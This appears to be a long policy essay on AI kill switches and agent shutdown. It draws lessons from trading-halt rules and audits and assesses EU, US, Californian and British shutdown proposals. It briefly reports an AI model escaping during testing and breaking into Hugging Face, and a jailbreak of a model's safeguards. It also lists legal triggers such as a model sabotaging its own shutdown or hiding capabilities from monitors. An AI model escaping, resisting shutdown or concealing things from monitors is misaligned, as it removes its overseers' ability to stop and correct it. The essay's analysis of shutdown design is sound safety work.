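| $47 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The share reopens at $48. If trading had simply resumed, the first large sell order might have met only a few early buyers and pushed the price far below that. The auction gives buyers time to arrive, and nobody gains by being first. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses with this kind of reopening because traders then have to submit their orders together instead of racing one another.

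Linked markets also need to reopen in the right order. In CME Group's current version of the short pause, described in *Velocity Logic*, pausing a futures contract also pauses the options based on it. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the futures resume, so options traders have a current futures price to work from. The exchange also cancels all the options' waiting mass quotes, which are prices that trading firms send in bulk, so that no one can trade on quotes from before the pause.

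Restarting an AI agent requires the same steps as reopening a market after a trading halt, except that there is no price to discover. The operator has to gather current information from everyone involved, discard instructions from before the stop, and restart each system after the ones it depends on. If the power company's repair-crew agent relies on the switching agent, the switching agent should restart first.

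### Restarting an agent

How quickly a data centre should reconnect to the grid depends on how long it was off. Utility Dive reports that Irish grid operators have proposed a rule for data centres that switch to backup power during a voltage dip. These centres would generally have to restore at least 90% of their demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. NERC, by contrast, wants large users to reconnect at a controlled rate. After half a second, power plants have barely adjusted to the loss of demand, so a quick return restores the balance. After several hours they have adjusted, and the sudden return of 1,260 megawatts would be a new shock.

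An AI agent paused for 30 seconds can often continue where it stopped. After a three-day pause, patients have phoned the hospital themselves, doctors have changed their plans, and staff have moved appointments by hand. The agent's plan is now wrong, even if the agent works perfectly. The agent should start a new session from current records, and staff should delete any old tasks still waiting for it.

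For the power company, the stop followed a data update that had swapped the labels on some switches. Its restart could have four stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Engineers have found and corrected the labels, checked every switch position against substation reports, and issued new credentials. |
| 2 | Read data and propose steps, which engineers carry out | The agent has made 300 correct proposals in a row. |
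| 3 | Run one sequence at a time, with an engineer approving each step | A full week has passed without a wrong instruction. |
| 4 | Run three sequences at a time, as before | |

A run of 300 correct proposals is fairly good evidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At one proposal a minute, the run takes five hours. Ten proposals would be enough to detect the original fault, which made half of all instructions wrong, because if that fault remained, ten correct proposals in a row would happen only about once in 1,000 attempts. The longer run is meant to catch smaller faults that the repair may have introduced. Even a 1% error rate could cut off 600 homes every 100 minutes, so the company still needs its hard blocks.

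Sometimes the operator knows that a model produced a dangerous instruction, but nobody can find out why. Keeping the agent off forever may be unrealistic, but restoring its full permissions would be risky. A reasonable compromise is to leave it at stage 2, where a person sees each proposal before anything happens, until there is an explanation or a replacement.

A restarted system also has to handle the work that built up during the stop. After a three-day stop, the hospital group would have 20,400 sessions waiting. If its agents can handle 12,000 a day and 10,000 new ones arrive each day, they will need about ten days to catch up. If the 40 booking staff also keep handling 3,200 a day, catching up will take about four days. The group should therefore keep the staff working in fallback mode after the agents return, until the backlog is nearly cleared.

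During those days, the agents would handle 12,000 sessions a day, which is 20% above normal, so a trigger that fires at 15% above normal would stop them again. The group should keep the trigger on, because the agents are least proven during this period, and limit them to 11,000 sessions a day. With the staff's help, they would then clear the work in about five days.

One named person should approve each increase in the agent's permissions. At the power company this could be the shift manager, with a second person confirming the final return to normal. Neither person's bonus or performance target should depend on getting the agent back quickly. The approval should record the cause of the stop, the checks done and any remaining restrictions, so that engineers on the next shift know what the agent may do and what to watch for.

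## Proving that the stop works

The power company assumes in all its plans that its stop button works. In the timetable, an engineer presses the button at 2:00 and the control system deletes the last waiting instruction at 2:05. Both times are guesses until somebody tests the button. A software update may have renamed the agent's account, so that the button now closes an unused account, or the engineer on duty may not know where the button is.

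Trading firms have had to review their controls every year since 2011 in the United States and since 2018 in the EU. Regulators have inspected enough of these reviews to show where they go wrong.

### What trading firms have to check

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to review the "effectiveness" of their controls annually but does not explicitly require them to test those controls. Brokers must conduct the review under written procedures and keep a record of it. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA describes periodic testing as the basis for this certification and asks firms how they use the results.

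The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, says the certification can share a document with another annual certification that FINRA requires. This saves paperwork, but an outsider can learn little about any one control from a single signature that covers so many.

RTS 6 divides the work among more people. Each year a firm's risk managers write a validation report on its algorithms, approval procedures and plans for disruption. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior managers approve it, and the firm must correct the faults it describes. The plans for disruption include the policy on when to use the kill functionality, and the firm must also test these plans every year. The European Commission requires firms to test their emergency contacts too, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in time.

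Before deploying or substantially changing an algorithm, a firm has to test it in an environment separate from the live one. An exchange, a broker or a vendor may provide this environment. Among other things, the firm has to show that it can switch the algorithm off if market stress requires it. The firm also runs a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm reads the exchange's data correctly and that its orders interact with the exchange's matching system as intended.

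A test in a trial environment can miss a fault that exists only on the live system. Knight's old code started up on one of eight servers, and a test on a copy of the other seven would have found nothing wrong. Yet RTS 6 requires firms to keep their annual stress tests, including those of the kill functionality, from affecting the live system. It does not expressly require them to test the kill switch on the live system at any other time.

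### What inspectors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The British regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data and met with the firms. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market.

The weaknesses were in how the firms managed those controls. Some had out-of-date policies or no written definition of a "material change", which requires new tests. Some had not recorded who was responsible for a control or who was allowed to operate an algorithm. A few self-assessments skipped entire topics, such as outsourced IT. The FCA did not publish how many firms had each fault. It disclosed in a reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had used attestations (formal confirmations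 from a firm) with two of the ten.

These findings do not show whether the firms' kill switches work. The published review does not mention kill functionality, and the FCA does not report watching anyone use it.

The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted EU regulators to jointly review pre-trade controls in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". It doesn't give the number of firms examined or the number that fell short. Some of its non-binding guidance is very basic, such as the explanation that a block is not a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it.

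In its *Thematic assessment of Algorithmic Trading Firms’ compliance with RTS 6* (2021), the Central Bank of Ireland criticised the lack of a formal plan for what the head of compliance or the trading staff should do after someone activates the kill switch. A firm without such a plan can cancel its orders but may then lose time working out who should call the exchange or who should deal with the shares it still holds. Most of the firms also wrote too little in their self-assessments about how they tested their algorithms and what their internal auditors did.

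When the Irish regulator returned to the subject in 2023, firms had clearer roles and better procedures, according to *Financial Services Regulation and Compliance* (2023), a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody. But some still kept poor records of material changes, and some had inadequate plans for disruption. Since the kill-switch policy belongs in those plans, some firms may still have lacked a usable policy.

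### Limits too high to stop anything

A control can be well documented and switched on but still useless. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) announced a $12.5 million penalty against the broker, which had set its order limits too high. For one stock, Merrill Lynch blocked only orders above 5 million shares, although only about 79,000 shares traded on a normal day. A mistaken order could have been 63 times the normal daily volume and still gone through.

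Lapses at Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In these disruptions, two companies' shares fell 99% and Google's fell almost 3% in less than a second, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* (2016). The SEC fined Merrill $12.5 million, and fines from exchanges brought the total to $15.5 million, according to Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016).

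Regulators are still finding the same fault. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange's complaints included a volume limit set too high to back up the firm's other controls. Until July 2025 the firm also had no system for recording and reviewing the soft blocks that traders overrode, so its managers could not reliably tell whether traders were dismissing a few warnings or nearly all of them.

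FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that the firm used a 5% price limit, while the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3%. The firm had no reasonable explanation for the difference.

FINRA fined another broker that had kept no record of why it chose its limits. With no reasons to examine, FINRA judged that some of the limits appeared too high to be effective, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls*. A manager who inherits an unexplained limit also cannot tell whether raising it is safe.

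In all these cases the firm had controls, so an inspector who asked only whether they existed would have been told, truthfully, that they did. More useful questions are what the limit would have stopped last year, who last changed it, and who would respond if it were triggered at three in the morning. Alerts at Citigroup's London desk went off within seconds, but the people covering for absent colleagues did not act on them.

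### Whether fines are large enough

Fines look large compared with the cost of the paperwork. The SEC estimates that an average broker spends about 160 hours a year, at $448 an hour, complying with the market access rule, plus $20,500 on outside costs, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. That comes to about $92,000 a year, so Merrill's SEC penalty would have covered these costs for more than 130 years.

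But paperwork is probably the cheaper part of compliance. A tight limit also blocks some legitimate orders, which may cost a large bank more than the records do. Merrill's penalty works out at no more than about $830,000 per disruption and came over two years after the last one, so a bank of that size could easily treat it as a cost of doing business.

A firm has a stronger motive to prevent an error when it bears the loss itself. Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what it had already lost, whereas Citigroup's fines of about £61.6 million exceeded its trading loss of $48 million. Fines matter most when the harm falls on other people, as it would for most faults in a hospital or a power network.

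Nobody can count the errors that fines have prevented, so the evidence on deterrence is thin. The TD Securities case does at least show that excessive limits persisted after Merrill's record penalty. Repeated inspections seem to have helped somewhat. The Irish regulator saw significant improvement two years after it had ordered individual firms to fix their problems, and the FCA found better self-assessments in 2025 than in 2018. But both regulators were judging the effect of their own work, and the most visible improvement was in documentation.

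A regulator could allow an AI agent to operate only if its stop has passed a test. Suppose the power company's agent saves it $50,000 a day. If the fine for an untested stop is $2 million, but the regulator catches only one offender in 20 each year, the expected fine is $100,000 a year, or two days' savings. If the company instead has to turn off its agent for 30 days after a failed test, it loses $1.5 million in savings.

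That penalty would also tempt the company to set itself easy tests, so someone outside the company should choose when each test takes place and what goes wrong in it.

### Testing the machinery every night

A test programme for agents has to check both the equipment and the people who use it, and these need different schedules. Suppose the company's stop fails one time in five. The chance that four quarterly drills would nevertheless all succeed is:

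0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Four successful drills in a year are therefore weak evidence that the stop is reliable. A run of 300 successes, the standard the agent's proposals must meet during a restart, would be much stronger evidence, but at four drills a year it would take 75 years.

Software can test the equipment much more often. The company could set up a test copy of the agent with its own account and a dummy switch that exists in the live control system but is not connected to any line. Every night, a program would trigger the stop for the test copy, which would then try to open the dummy switch. The control system should reject the instruction, and the login service should refuse the test copy's credentials. After 300 nights without a failure, the company would have good evidence that this part of the stop path works, provided nothing important had changed in the meantime.

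The nightly test should include the limits. If the agent may send no more than 120 instructions an hour, the test copy sends 121 and the control system should block the last one. This shows that the limit works but not that it is low enough. To check that, the company compares the limit with the busiest normal hour of the past year and records why it chose that margin. Such a comparison would have shown that Merrill's 5-million-share limit was far too high.

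ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control is triggered. A count of zero may mean that nothing went wrong or that the limit is far too high, so the firm should review the control.

### Running a drill on the live system

The nightly test does not show whether an engineer will notice a fault and press the button. The company needs unannounced drills to test this, using a simulated fault and a button that actually stops the system.

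An outside inspector chooses the day and swaps the labels on several dummy switches, so the agent starts sending them wrong instructions. Simulated meter readings make it look as if homes are losing power. None of the engineers know about the drill except one safety officer, who watches the real network and can end the drill at any moment. When an engineer presses the button, the agent really loses its access, and the staff have to take over its real sequences.

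The inspector measures stop time from the control system's log, because people under pressure judge durations poorly. The log should also show when the alert appeared and when the engineer pressed the button, since a slow alert and a hesitant engineer can produce the same total but need different remedies.

After the stop, the inspector tries each of the agent's credentials on every system the agent could reach. With 12 credentials and five systems, there are 60 attempts, and all of them should fail. The inspector must include tokens that were still valid when the stop began, since a new login attempt doesn't test whether those tokens still work.

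The list of credentials may be incomplete, so the inspector also compares it with the past month's login records from the systems that received the agent's instructions. Any login by the agent with an unlisted credential counts as a failure, even if the credential no longer works. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to compare their own logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others.

At least one drill a year should take place at night or during a holiday, without the usual shift manager or the engineer who knows the agent best. The inspector should also call the vendor's and the model developer's emergency numbers. In another drill, the inspector should disable the button so staff have to use the physical switch.

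The company might use these figures:

| What the inspector measures | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop time, with or without the usual staff | 3 minutes or less | More than 5 minutes |
| Stop time with the button disabled | 2 minutes 30 seconds or less | More than 3 minutes |
| Agent instructions carried out after the control system confirms the stop | None | One or more |
| Credentials that still work, or are missing from the list | None | One or more |
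| Time until every sequence is at a hold point | 15 minutes or less | More than 30 minutes |
| Time until the vendor and the model developer answer | 10 minutes or less | More than 30 minutes |

A test fails if the stop takes so long that a real fault of this kind would cut off more than 1,500 homes, the most the company can tolerate. The stop-time limit is lower with the button disabled because an instruction already waiting may still take effect.

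If a result falls between the two columns, the company has a month to fix the problem and repeat the drill. After a failure, and until the company passes, the agent may only propose steps for engineers to carry out. Staff should not be punished for a failed drill, or they will find ways to learn the date in advance.

### Testing again after a change

A passed drill is evidence about the system as it was on that day. ESMA suggests that trading firms consider new tests when they change a kill switch's logic, an alert's trigger or an outside supplier, or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

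A deadline for stopping one model may be too long for its replacement. Suppose the power company's next model sends three instructions a minute instead of one. The mislabelled switches would then cut off 900 homes a minute instead of 300, reaching the company's limit of 1,500 in 1 minute 40 seconds. A stop that took three minutes would have passed the previous drill, but 2,700 homes would now lose power. The new model may also create sub-agents that the old one never used. The company should recalculate the deadline and run a full drill before giving a new model its normal permissions.

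A new permission usually needs only a short test. The company gives it to the test copy, operates the stop and confirms that the permission no longer works. The company could also require a full drill after every ten changes, however minor, because small changes can add up.

A company can't rely on a shutdown test if the model or its software changes without the company's knowledge. Its contracts should require suppliers to give notice of every update and let the company delay an update until it has run the test. ESMA wants trading firms to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. A company can check that it has the same ability by stopping the agent during a drill without calling the supplier first.

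For each material change to trading software, RTS 6 requires a record of when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The same record would suit changes to an AI agent. Some firms in the FCA's review also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, and an inspector could usefully do the same.

### Records that an outsider can check

An outside inspector needs access to the original logs as well as the company's summary. The summary can be a single page listing the fault, the times, the credentials tried, any failures, and who will fix them by when. The drill should count only if the regulator can calculate the stop time from the logs and get the same answer as the company.

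The inspector should not work for the agent's vendor or depend on the managers who run the agent. Some firms in the FCA's review had external auditors check their self-assessments, which often led to a list of improvements that the firms then tracked. An auditor who only reads documents can miss a stop button that does not work, so auditors should also attend some drills. The chief executive could still sign an annual certificate, but it should give the measured stop times and any failures instead of stating only that the company complies.

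### The danger of live drills

A drill on a live system can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. An engineer who takes over a switching sequence may open the wrong switch, or miss a real fault while handling the simulated one. The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading keeps stress tests away from live markets, evidently because of such risks. But it also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and a test on a copy of the system can only partly show that they can.

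The power company can compare the outages that drills might cause with those they would prevent. Suppose a serious fault in the agent occurs once every five years, the stop fails one time in five, and each failure lets the fault run for another ten minutes, cutting off 3,000 more homes. Failed stops would then cut off an average of 120 homes a year. If drills reduced the failure rate to one in 20, the average would fall by 90, to 30. If each of four annual drills had a 1-in-1,000 chance of cutting off 600 homes, the drills themselves would cut off an average of 2.4 homes a year. They would be worthwhile as long as that chance stayed below about 1 in 27 per drill.

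These figures are invented, and they leave out danger to life. The company should not hold a drill while a crew is working on any line the agent could make live, however favourable the average looks. It should also approach a full drill in stages:

1. **Talk it through.** Staff explain, in order, what each of them would do. This costs almost nothing and can reveal a missing phone number or a dispute about who has stop authority.
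2. **Use a copy.** Staff stop the agent in a trial environment, including at twice its busiest workload, with faults too dangerous to imitate on the live network.
3. **Stop an idle agent.** Staff operate the real button at night, when the agent has no sequences under way.
4. **Stop one sequence.** The agent is working on a single line, demand is low and spare engineers are present.
5. **Hold an unannounced drill.** The agent has its normal workload, and only the safety officer knows about the test.

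Trading firms already introduce algorithms in a similar way. The FCA found that some firms sent small pilot trades to the live market and watched them closely before allowing more. A company that fails a stage should repeat it before moving to the next.

Some systems should never reach the last stage, a surprise drill during live operation. A hospital cannot reasonably hold one with an agent that adjusts the oxygen supply of patients on ventilators. It could instead connect a ventilator to an artificial lung in a room on the same ward, stop its agent without warning, and time how long the nurses on duty take to control the ventilator by hand. It could also test the real stop on each ventilator between patients.

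Those tests would not show how the staff would manage if every agent on the ward stopped at once. The hospital can reduce that uncertainty by limiting how many patients depend on the agents. If a nurse needs two minutes to take over one ventilator, and a patient can safely wait four minutes on the last approved setting, each nurse can take over two in time. A ward with five nurses free to respond should then let agents control no more than ten ventilators, and fewer at night if fewer nurses are on duty.

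## Judging the AI shutdown rules in force or proposed

The hypothetical power company chose its own deadline, limits and drills. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and Britain have begun to make some of those choices for developers and operators, or at least to propose them. Seven questions show how much each rule settles:

1. **Scope.** Which systems must someone be able to stop, and what state must they end in?
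2. **Trigger.** What condition starts the stop, and how much evidence does it take?
3. **Speed.** How much time may pass between the first harmful action and the last?
4. **Authority.** Who may order the stop, and who can review or end the order?
5. **Reach.** Does the stop cover the agent's credentials, sub-agents and pending instructions?
6. **Side effects.** Who keeps the service running during the stop, and what has to happen before a restart?
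7. **Proof.** Who tests the stop, how often, and who sees the results?

The company's mislabelled switches are a convenient test case. Its agent is opening the wrong switches and cutting off an average of 300 homes a minute, and the company can tolerate a total of no more than 1,500 homes being cut off.

### Rules for whoever runs the AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for stopping an AI system between the provider, which sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer must also suspend use of the system and inform the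 provider and the national regulator if it has reason to think the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions.

Under these duties, the power company's engineers would not need proof that the agent was at fault, and they would have a legal reason to stop it before looking for the cause. Knight Capital's staff had no such instruction and left their router running while they tried to repair it.

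But neither article sets a time limit. At 300 homes a minute, the difference between a company that takes three minutes to suspend a faulty agent and one that takes 30 is 8,100 homes. Article 14 also doesn't mention instructions that the agent has already sent. A regulator could argue that a network with wrong instructions waiting at its substations is not in a safe state, but the provider might not have designed the stop to deal with them.

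The same article has to cover traffic systems, water supplies and electricity networks, which is the best defence of its loose wording. A button that cuts everything off at once would suit some of these and be dangerous in others, so it makes sense to require a safe state and let engineers define it. However, a provider might offer a pause that leaves the agent's permissions in place and call it "a similar procedure". European standards bodies are supposed to supply the missing detail, but their work is late.

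It is also uncertain whether the Act would treat the switching agent as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property, which would seem to include the agent. But the recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, an AI system that monitors the network for danger would be covered, while one that operates the switches might not be, which seems backwards because the second can do more damage.

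The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Changes made in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list, largely because the standards were not ready. Companies fairly complained that they could not design to standards that did not exist. But the delay can leave systems without a rule for longer than 16 months, because those on the market before the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A private utility that installs an agent in 2026 could run it for years without having to meet Article 14.

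Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 also puts its duty on the operator. The bill's short title referred to shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI, and its first version contained a real shutdown requirement. That version would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to test a plan for continuing without the AI.

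The enacted text is much weaker. An operator whose critical infrastructure is wholly or partly controlled by AI must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as that of the US standards agency, NIST. NIST's framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system that isn't performing as intended, but the operator only has to consider the framework.

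Supporters can argue that an operator knows its equipment better than a legislature does, and that a fixed rule would soon be out of date. These are good reasons to let the operator choose the method, but they don't justify making the ability to return to human control optional, or delaying the policy until the system is already running.

The rest of the Montana law limits the state itself, requiring any government restriction on the lawful use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order to stop an agent that is blacking out a town would presumably meet that test, but an official would have to be ready to defend it.

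### The AI Kill Switch Act

A single utility cannot correct a fault in a model that it shares with 50 others, which is the main reason to put duties on developers as well. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would do this. It would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to make rules requiring certain companies to be able to:

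- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the model down.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. It applies to a company only if the company offers such a system to others, for example as an online service, and if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The power company meets neither condition because it uses a large model but doesn't sell access to one, so the bill would not require it to have a stop button. Most hospitals, railways and water companies would be outside the bill for the same reason.

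Even for developers, the boundary could move with cloud prices. If a model took $120 million of computing to develop and cloud prices then fell by 20%, the same computing would cost $96 million. Unless the Secretary based the cost on prices at the time of development, the law would stop covering the model even though it was no safer. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions every year, which could correct this but could also bring in more companies.

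**When the government could step in.** The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system's unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
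- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The $100 million figure is less restrictive than it looks, because the other three kinds have no minimum level of harm. One example of loss of control is a system that behaves contrary to instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. The power company's agent might qualify after its first wrong switch, or it might not qualify at all, because it is trying to do the approved job with the wrong labels it was given.

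This breadth lets the government act before people die, but it also gives an official wide discretion. Models fail to follow instructions fairly often, so an administration with a grudge against a developer could probably find an example in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. The main protection is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

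The government might have been unable to use the bill's new power in either of the incidents that inspired it, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face and the jailbreak behind the June order against Anthropic. The OpenAI model was being tested when it escaped. Lawyers could argue that the test stopped being controlled at that point, but the developer could argue the opposite. In the jailbreak case, Amazon's researchers were probing Fable's safeguards, which looks like the kind of testing that the bill excludes.

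The sponsors also describe a graduated framework, from slowing a model to shutting it down, but under the bill's text the Secretary only has to consider requiring one. The measures to consider include throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These are the right subjects, but the bill would be stronger if it required the Secretary to address them rather than only consider them.

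The Secretary would issue an order through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable" after the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection.

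A notice that arrives after the model has been shut down is little help to an engineer halfway through a switching sequence. The developer may be able to warn control rooms first, but the bill does not require it.

The developer would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime. The Secretary, who would be reviewing their own order, would have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. An order could therefore last a week before the developer exhausted this step. The developer would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would have no expiry date. The Secretary would have to report the reasons for it to Congress but would not be expressly required to give them to the developer.

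This is still an improvement on the June order. It names a responsible official, defines the grounds, and lets that official suspend one account instead of using nationality as a substitute. Each developer would also operate its own kill switch, so there would be no single government control for an intruder to capture, which is the greatest danger of a compulsory switch.

A company could owe up to $2 million a day for violating the law and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. Defying an emergency order for 18 days, the length of time Fable was off, could cost $360 million. That would be most of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would earn about $2.5 billion in the same 18 days, so the fine alone might not persuade it to switch off its main product. The Attorney General could also seek a court order,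 which would probably matter more than the fine.

The bill does not require testing the stop before an emergency. The compulsory audit comes only after the developer has confirmed that it obeyed an order. The first compulsory rules would be due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and CISA's voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. The Secretary could include drills in the compulsory rules but would not have to.

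A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to look for faults in their own switches. But a developer that found its switch broken could keep selling access to the model for up to a month while it made repairs, with no duty to limit what the model did.

Supporters quoted by Lieu's office make a stronger case for the principle than for these details. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes and argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. A hospital, for example, might pay more for an agent it can stop. The office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed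 shutdown capability, though it is much harder to agree on who may use the switch.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. That includes the other federal proposals on the subject, Senate bill 5417 and Representative Kean's House bill. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### California returns to an idea it rejected

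In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

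Governor Newsom changed course after the incidents of summer 2026. On September 18 he ordered two state agencies to recommend new safety rules by November 16, including a way to require a kill switch, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on advice from four outside experts.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises proposals that would require companies to develop containment protocols, including a way to shut down their models, and to have those protocols verified. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company refused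 to contain a system that had gone wrong.

That order of events is sensible, but the state needs to know about the incident. The report would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A 48-hour deadline is still far too long to help the power company, but it could help other customers using the same model, who may not have had the fault yet.

California's proposals are strongest in how they would verify that shutdown works. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency, and the state would license independent auditors. The experts also suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers who hire them. Fear of losing a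 client makes it harder for an auditor to fail that client's kill switch.

Newsom's own 2024 objection also applies to the new plan, which places the shutdown duty on developers regardless of how their customers use the models.

Many of the largest developers are in California, so an order from that one state could stop agents in hospitals and control rooms across the country. Newsom argues that the state has to act because the federal government has not. That may justify passing a law, but a hospital in Ohio would still need to know whom to call when its agent stops. A bill would need to require warning for critical operators outside California.

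These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

### Britain's last-resort power

The British proposal would target data centres rather than AI developers. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel was seeking to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services and some technology companies. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with Sobel on the text. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the amendment as a power to close data centres when AI threatens a large-scale emergency. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it.

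Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed that regulations could let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important network or information systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A risk of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure would be enough, so the minister could act before the disruption happened. This trigger therefore comes earlier than the main harm threshold in the American bill, and it is harder to abuse than the bill's loss-of-control category.

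The amendment covers emergency exercises and reopening, which the American bill largely leaves to officials. Data centre operators would have to hold regular exercises to make sure they could receive a direction and carry it out safely. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaching these requirements would be a criminal offence.

The minister would have to explain the direction to Parliament within seven days. If officials went further and closed premises or turned off systems themselves, they would also have to give the operator written reasons, and the High Court could cancel the measures or order compensation. Compensation is useful because it gives an operator that has done nothing wrong less reason to resist, and gives the minister a reason to avoid shutting down more than necessary. But the amendment attaches these rights to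 the enforcement powers, so an operator that obeyed the first direction might not have them.

This power would be too broad for the case of the mislabelled switches. A minister could name a single AI system, but the data centre operator might not be able to tell which of thousands of rented machines was running the power company's agent. If so, it would have to close the whole facility. The amendment also wouldn't cover a model running abroad, as a British company's AI might well be.

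ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords later in the year and called them a "vital safety net" for critical infrastructure.

The government rejected the proposal on September 11. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) reports the Cabinet Office's position that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's report of the government's reasoning that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

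This is a strong objection to relying on the switch against a foreign attacker or a superintelligence. It is much weaker when the threat is a faulty agent in a British hospital, where the agent, the patients and the people able to stop it may all be in the same building. A duty on operators to stop their own AI would be useful whatever happened abroad, but neither the amendment nor the government's reply addressed that duty directly.

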